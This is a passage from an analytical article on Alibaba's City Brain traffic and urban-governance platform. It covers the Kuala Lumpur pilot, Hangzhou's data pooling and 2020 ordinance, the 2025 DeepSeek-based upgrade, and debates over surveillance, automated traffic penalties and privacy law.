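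Alibaba forecast that the partnership could "reduce travel time by 12%". In Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba and Sena to develop smart traffic solution to ease congestion* (2019), Leong called the proof of concept successful but gave no figures. He also could not give a date for the first phase, because Sena was still identifying critical locations and had not yet discussed expansion with City Hall.

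In *Kuala Lumpur Smart Mobility*, Guo and Leong (2025) report much larger gains, with the average commute falling from 35 minutes to 27 and emergency response times from 18 minutes to 11. But they took their data from government reports and technical notes. They also assess City Brain together with the city's older traffic-information network and the SMART Tunnel, which doubles as a flood defence, so City Brain's separate effect can't be determined from these figures.

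The figures are also too large to attribute to a city-centre pilot. A cut from 35 minutes to 27 is 22.9 percent, almost twice the 12 percent Alibaba said was possible. Even if a 12 percent saving had applied to the whole journey, the commute would have taken nearly 31 minutes, and most commuters spend part of their drive outside the city centre. Neither Alibaba nor its Malaysian partners appear to have published a measured result for the project.

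City Brain probably no longer runs in Kuala Lumpur. City Hall's smart-city plan for 2021–2025 includes "Smart Traffic Management" but never mentions City Brain or Alibaba. City Hall summarizes the plan in its *Application Form for Smart City Project Formulation Study*, a request for Japanese support to develop an "urban observatory" that would collect the city's data and share it between departments. City Brain was supposed to do much of this. The summary also lists data sharing between agencies as an unsolved problem.

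Other companies now do the traffic work in Kuala Lumpur. Lim (2025) reports in *ITMax secures a three-year, RM42 million contract* that City Hall appointed the Malaysian firm ITMax in 2023 to install smart traffic controllers, and in December 2025 gave it a three-year contract worth 42 million ringgit to operate and maintain the city's smart lights. ITMax's system combines cameras, AI analysis and adaptive signal control, which closely matches the 2018 description of City Brain. Hill (2025) reports in *PTV creates city-wide model for Kuala Lumpur* that the traffic-software company PTV Group will provide prediction and monitoring for 130 kilometres of main routes.

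DBKL says its command centre manages 615 junctions with traffic lights, more than twice as many as the City Brain pilot was meant to cover. If ITMax's contract covers all of them, it costs about 23,000 ringgit per junction per year. Nobody seems to have announced the end of City Brain, but it is more likely that the pilot never found a long-term operator than that Alibaba's software is still running somewhere in the network. According to OpenGov Asia, MDEC had been looking for private partners to take over the pilot from the start.

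### Nanchang and the case against driving bans

Wang Jian has promoted a more ambitious use of the idea in Nanchang, the capital of Jiangxi province in south-eastern China. The UN-Habitat report by Wang and colleagues presents the city's "No Traffic Restrictions" scheme as a pioneering example of managing congestion without limiting who may drive. Many large Chinese cities, including Hangzhou, restrict driving by number plate. Wang argues that a city with good data should be able to use its roads more efficiently instead.

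Webster's formula suggests when this can work. The earlier junction had 10 seconds of lost time per cycle and flow ratios that added up to 0.75. A ban that kept one car in five off the road would lower that total to 0.60 and the best cycle length from 80 seconds to 50. Lifting the ban would bring back the traffic, but an 80-second cycle could handle it.

At a busier junction, the flow ratios might add up to 0.76 with the driving ban in place and 0.95 without it. At 0.95, the formula gives an absurd cycle of 400 seconds. In a two-minute cycle, only 110 of the 120 seconds are usable green, or about 0.92 of the time. That is less than the 0.95 required, so queues grow however the software divides the green. Better timing can therefore replace a driving ban only where junctions have spare capacity.

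The absence of a driving ban doesn't prove success, because a city can let everyone drive and still be congested. A useful evaluation would compare peak speeds and vehicle counts before and after the scheme, and set them against those of similar cities. The KDD Cup contest can't replace these measurements because it was a simulation.

### The rivals and the name

In the 2000s, IBM and other Western companies dominated the market for digital city systems in China. Caprotti and Liu describe how Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei took their place. Each could build on an existing business. Wu lists Huawei's 5G networks, Hikvision's surveillance systems and the transport AI of Baidu and Didi among the industry's main products. In 2020, Tencent announced plans for "Net City", a district in Shenzhen that would include its headquarters and staff housing. Hikvision and Dahua, another camera maker,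 worked with Alibaba on the Hangzhou system while exporting their own city packages.

As the market grew, "city brain" became a generic name, so a city that says it has one may never have bought anything from Alibaba. Liu Feng, an official of the Chinese Society of Command and Control, has used the name for Huawei's system, which he hopes will grow into a provincial brain, a national brain and finally a "world digital brain". His society has a special committee on urban brains. Wang, who now directs the research institute Zhejiang Lab, describes City Brain in the UN-Habitat report as a non-profit initiative that he helped to launch with nearly 20 institutions and companies. The report's examples include traffic around hospitals in Chengdu, school places in Shenzhen and drone dispatch in Guangzhou.

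Alibaba still sells a product called City Brain. In January 2026, its product page, *City brain*, listed incident detection, public safety, traffic-signal control and the planning of bus and taxi services. Alibaba also used the "brain" label for factory, airport, hospital and environmental monitoring products. The sales pitch for City Brain is dated, however. The page cites a data-sorting record from 2015, and the results it advertises come from central Hangzhou, Xiaoshan and Suzhou, with none from Kuala Lumpur, the first foreign customer.

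## From traffic to running the city, and the dispute over data and surveillance

City Brain needed police footage and location data from a map app to retime traffic lights. Most of Hangzhou's next plans for it required records held by other departments. In 2017, the city set up a Bureau of Data Resource to standardise its use of digital data in public services and make more use of the data collected by platforms like City Brain. Caprotti and Liu argue that City Brain made such a change necessary because the government needed a better way to deal with the companies and agencies that exchanged data with it.

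Pooling the records was difficult. Caprotti and Liu (2019), in *Emerging platform urbanism in China*, describe Chinese urban data as scattered among agencies, partly offline and often in overlapping sets that are hard to reconcile. Even so, Hangzhou had put data from 68 departments online by April 2020, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to support ‘city brain’ plan with legislation* (2020). Separate exchanges between every pair of departments would require 68 × 67 / 2, or 2,278, arrangements, whereas a central system needs only one connection per department. Much of the benefit the city claims for City Brain comes from this hub, which would be useful even without AI.

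By January 2019, when the city released its first management standard for City Brain, the system's uses had expanded beyond traffic to include healthcare, tourism, environmental protection and police services, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou issues first regulatory standard on City Brain system* (2019). Cameras in Hangzhou now also check for broken street lights and missing manhole covers, and the software sends out repair orders.

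### Parking, subsidies and tourism

Hangzhou's old records showed about 740,000 parking spaces. Wang and colleagues report that the city found 1.82 million when it connected its car parks to City Brain. Officials who thought they needed new car parks had relied on a count that missed more than half of the existing spaces.

Registered drivers can leave most of the city's paid car parks without stopping and pay afterwards, which cuts the time at the exit from 30 seconds to under 2. Wang and colleagues put the total saving at more than 3 million hours over 380 million payments. This roughly matches a saving of 28 seconds per payment, which comes to 2.96 million hours. That calculation leaves out the time saved for drivers waiting behind.

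Their other parking claim is weaker. The average space now serves 1.85 cars a day, up from 1.6, which they equate to building 250,000 new spaces. But spaces also turn over faster when more people are looking for parking, and the number of cars in Hangzhou was growing quickly.

Qinqing Online, a service for businesses, pays out government subsidies. A company used to need seven documents, and its application took more than a month to pass through several departments. Now the company logs in and submits a pledge, the software checks its eligibility against government records, and the money arrives within seconds. During the pandemic, the city used the service to distribute national emergency aid. In one week, the service ran 360,000 checks and made 149,000 payments totalling 10.9 billion yuan, an average of about 73,000 yuan each.

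These payments are fast because no official approves them, but that also means nobody is there to notice when a company's records are out of date. The other 211,000 checks may include repeats and checks on companies that did not qualify, but the software could also have turned down some eligible companies. Wang and colleagues do not give an error rate.

The city linked ticketing systems, hotel software and the gates at scenic sites, aiming to get tourists through a gate in 20 seconds and checked in to a hotel in 30. It estimates that an extra hour of sightseeing per tourist would raise annual tourism revenue by about 10 billion yuan. The scheme had served 10.4 million visitors in total. That would be about 960 yuan from each of them for a single hour, so the city must be assuming that the service will reach far more people.

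Wang presents all this as progress on his 10 percent question, because the city gets more out of the parking spaces, roads and hours it already has. He and his colleagues also credit City Brain with holding Hangzhou's congestion index roughly steady while the number of cars rose by 65 percent. But Wang himself argues that registered cars are a poor measure of traffic. If only a tenth of them are moving at peak times, a 65 percent rise in registrations need not mean 65 percent more cars on the road, and City Brain may have had much less extra traffic to handle.

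### The pandemic and the ordinance

In June 2020, Alibaba Cloud said its platform had played an important role in handling COVID-19 emergencies in Chinese cities where it had been tested (Hangzhou government, 2020). This is the supplier's own assessment, made during a product announcement.

Hangzhou was also the first Chinese city to introduce a health code, a QR code that residents showed as part of epidemic control. In the April 2020 announcement about its City Brain plan, the city government said it would use the code more widely after the epidemic, in healthcare, public transport and services for the elderly. The suggestion to make the code permanent caused an intense backlash among residents, according to RADII's *Major Chinese City Pushes Back Against Widespread Facial Recognition*. The city discussed the code and City Brain together, but it did not say that City Brain ran the code.

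The same announcement included a promise of a law. The standing committee of Hangzhou's People's Congress adopted the Hangzhou Ordinance on City Brain-Empowered Urban Governance on October 27, 2020, and its provincial counterpart approved it on November 27. President Xi Jinping visited City Brain's command centre that year and praised this kind of city management, so the project had support at the highest level.

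Article 3 defines City Brain as "a digital system and modern urban infrastructure", made up of a central system, platforms, a "digital cockpit" (the officials' dashboard) and applications. By that definition it is a public utility, and it would still be City Brain under the law if the city replaced Alibaba. Article 5 makes the city government responsible for leading the work and including it in development plans, while districts and counties promote it locally.

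According to Wang and colleagues, the ordinance's main practical effect was to make data sharing between departments compulsory. In their view, this solved an old problem in which a department could block a service by refusing to share the records it depended on. Wang likes to ask officials what the "traffic light" in their department is and where its "camera" is. The traffic light is what they can act on, and the camera is the data that should guide them, which often belongs to someone else.

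The opening articles are less specific about residents. Article 1 lists protecting citizens' lawful rights among the ordinance's purposes, and Article 4 lists "security controllability" among its principles. These aims don't establish how long the city may keep a record of where a driver's car has been, or who is liable if the software mistakes it for another.

### Two systems called City Brain 3.0

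Alibaba released City Brain 3.0 in June 2020. Caprotti and Liu describe closer integration of data and a promise to improve a city's digital "immunity" to disasters. In the standard example, the software would track a typhoon before landfall, model its path through the city and activate the emergency services in advance.

Hangzhou launched its own City Brain 3.0 on March 31, 2025, as an upgrade to the city government's system. It uses DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, according to China Daily's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025). Chatbots make up much of what residents see. Jingxiao'ai, a virtual police officer, guides people through tasks such as household registration, and Yibao'er answers questions about medical insurance. Hanghaomeng offers online consultations for sleep disorders and had already served 1.8 million users.

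The 2025 version also has tools for monitoring the city, including one that checks geological surveys for construction risks. It had issued 2,434 alerts on 1,743 projects, or about 1.4 per project. This could mean that the software catches many real dangers or that it warns about nearly everything. China Daily does not report how many alerts were correct.

Alibaba's present role is unclear, because nobody appears to have published how the company and the city currently divide the work. China Daily does not mention Alibaba or its Qwen language models. The choice of DeepSeek doesn't settle the matter, because DeepSeek publishes its models for others to run, and the city could run one on Alibaba's cloud or on someone else's computers. Some personal ties remain. Dazhi Shi, one of Wang's co-authors on the UN-Habitat report, directs Alibaba Cloud's research office.

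By mid-2026, the city was comparing its digital government to an octopus. The Hangzhou government's *The Art of Governance* mentions robots that help with traffic, flood warnings in underpasses, AI assistants at service centres, and QR codes on residential buildings that connect each household with community workers. It does not use the name City Brain. The city may simply have preferred a new image for a promotional article, since many of these functions match those it had advertised under the old name.

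### Searching for people and punishing drivers

Hua Xiansheng said in 2017 that the video index that finds a car could also find a criminal suspect. Supporters can reply that police everywhere use camera footage to look for suspects, and that finding a kidnapper's car in minutes is a good thing. But the software also reduces the work a search takes. Min Wanli estimated that watching all of Hangzhou's footage would take 150,000 officers, which shows how much privacy people once had simply because nobody had time to look. When a search takes seconds, the police can run one over a minor matter, or for no good reason.

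Pooling data makes surveillance more powerful. A hotel check-in, a parking payment and a ticket scan each reveal little, but someone could combine them with camera records to reconstruct most of a visitor's day. Wang and colleagues describe these links as a way to shorten queues and do not report anyone using them to follow people, though the links would work for either purpose.

Searches can also implicate the wrong people. Suppose a system compares a suspect's picture with images of all 12.38 million permanent residents of Hangzhou and wrongly matches only one person in 100,000. It would return about 124 innocent people along with the suspect. Police would have to rule them out, which could mean visiting some of them. Searching only the cameras near a crime would greatly reduce the number, which is one reason to limit searches by place and time.

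For City Brain's first five years, China had no general law on personal data. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on November 1, 2021, and China Briefing's *China’s Personal Information Protection Law* (2021) compares its importance to that of the European Union's data-protection regulation. The law allows cameras in public places only where public security requires them, and requires a person's separate consent to use the images for anything else. State bodies may process personal data only as far as their legal duties require.

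That restricts a company that wants to reuse street footage for advertising much more than it restricts the police. Looking for a suspect is a public-security purpose, and the law does not require officers to ask a court before they search. State bodies must normally tell people that their data is being processed, unless this would interfere with official duties. The subject of an improper search may therefore never learn of it, and so never be able to challenge it.

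Hangzhou's best-known privacy rule prohibits residential compounds from requiring fingerprints or facial recognition for entry, as Xinhua reported in *Compulsory use of bioinformation prohibited in east China city* (2020). RADII dates the decision to October 26, 2020, the day before the city adopted the City Brain ordinance. The rule does not cover cameras on public roads, which residents cannot opt out of.

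In their 2020 paper, Caprotti and Liu acknowledge the surveillance side of City Brain but conclude that its use had not so far been "overtly oppressive". They also found little sign of public conflict over it. Their evidence on this is limited because they mainly interviewed executives and officials, who are not the people most likely to suffer from a police search.

Automated penalties affect many more people. A taxi driver told Caprotti and Liu that he could lose three licence points and 100 yuan if the system misread a scene. He was probably more worried about the points. Chinese drivers have 12, so four such mistakes within a year could bar him from driving until he had retrained and passed a test. Taxi drivers are especially at risk because they spend all day driving past the cameras.

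A person should check the footage before anyone is punished, and China's revised Administrative Penalty Law has required this since July 2021. Authorities must review camera records before using them as evidence, and must make it easy for the accused to see the records and respond. The driver gave his interview in 2018, before that rule existed. Even now, contesting a 100-yuan fine may cost a driver more in lost fares than paying it. Many mistakes could therefore go uncorrected, and low appeal rates would not show that the system is accurate. The city could test accuracy better by rechecking a random sample of penalties and publishing the error rate.

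### Who shaped the system

Caprotti and Liu's paper on Hangzhou is about platform urbanism, geographers' term for cities increasingly run through digital platforms that link government, firms and residents. They visited the city twice in 2018, for two months in total, interviewed 11 technology executives, 5 city officials and 2 taxi drivers, and joined tours and industry events. What they found differed from the account critics of smart cities often give, in which a technology company imposes its product on a passive local government.

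Seven employees of the city's transport department took part in designing City Brain. Officials asked for particular figures and indices, and Alibaba built them. One official recalled his leader's instruction that the software should meet the department's demands rather than determine the design. The state also had influence through other suppliers, such as the camera maker Hikvision, in which state-owned enterprises held a stake of more than 40 percent. Higher levels of government could also refuse permission. For example, Hangzhou wanted to launch digital identity cards, but Guangzhou got the permit.

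This is good evidence that the city was not a passive customer, but weaker evidence about who had more power, since officials have an obvious reason to tell visiting researchers that they are in charge. The geographers Caprotti and Liu themselves warn in their 2019 paper that companies hold most of the skills and computing power needed to process urban data, and also attract the best engineers. A department can specify the index it wants but may be unable to check how the supplier calculates it.

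Residents had much less influence than either. Caprotti and Liu describe them as mostly unwitting experimental subjects who supplied the data that made the system work but had little means of changing it. They add that digital services may leave older inequalities in place. A migrant worker, for example, can use a city's apps and still lack access to its public services.

Wang and colleagues answer that City Brain is "people-centred" and that the city judges it by public satisfaction. They can point to the parking service, which lets drivers leave a car park in two seconds and has 4.8 million registered users. But registration is voluntary, while drivers cannot opt out of passing traffic cameras. Satisfaction surveys also come after officials have decided what to build. Wang and colleagues recommend public participation, ethics reviews and audits of important algorithms, which would address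 part of the criticism. However, they offer these as guidelines for cities in general and do not show that Hangzhou has carried them out.

### Governing by forecast

A system that forecasts traffic jams, floods and construction accidents encourages officials to act before these happen. The urban scholars Cugurullo and Xu have studied city brains as a form of this "anticipatory governance". The worry is that predictions could replace political decisions. For example, software can estimate how long the queues will be under two signal plans, but it can't determine whether ten seconds of a bus passenger's time should count for more than ten seconds of a driver's. Somebody has to decide that, and if the decision is built into the software's settings, residents may not know it was made.

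This objection is weak in the case of a typhoon. A forecast doesn't change the storm's path, and everyone can see afterwards whether it was right. Few people would want the city to wait for a political debate before closing an underpass that is about to flood.

Forecasts about people are harder to judge because people react to them. If the software predicts a jam and drivers avoid the road, the jam may never form, and a useful prediction will look wrong. In policing, a wrong forecast can look right. If software sends more officers to a neighbourhood, they will record more offences there. Those records will seem to confirm the forecast even if the neighbourhood has no more crime than others, and collecting more of them won't correct the error.

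Wang and colleagues share some of these concerns. They want the law to require algorithms to be transparent, explainable and open to audit, so that "black-box technologies" don't undermine accountable decisions. But they describe the ultimate goal as a city with an organism's capacity for "holistic cognition, global coordination, and autonomous evolution". An organism has, for most purposes, one set of interests, whereas Hangzhou's 12 million residents disagree about parking, traffic and how much the police should know. Better coordination between departments does not settle whose preferences the city should follow.
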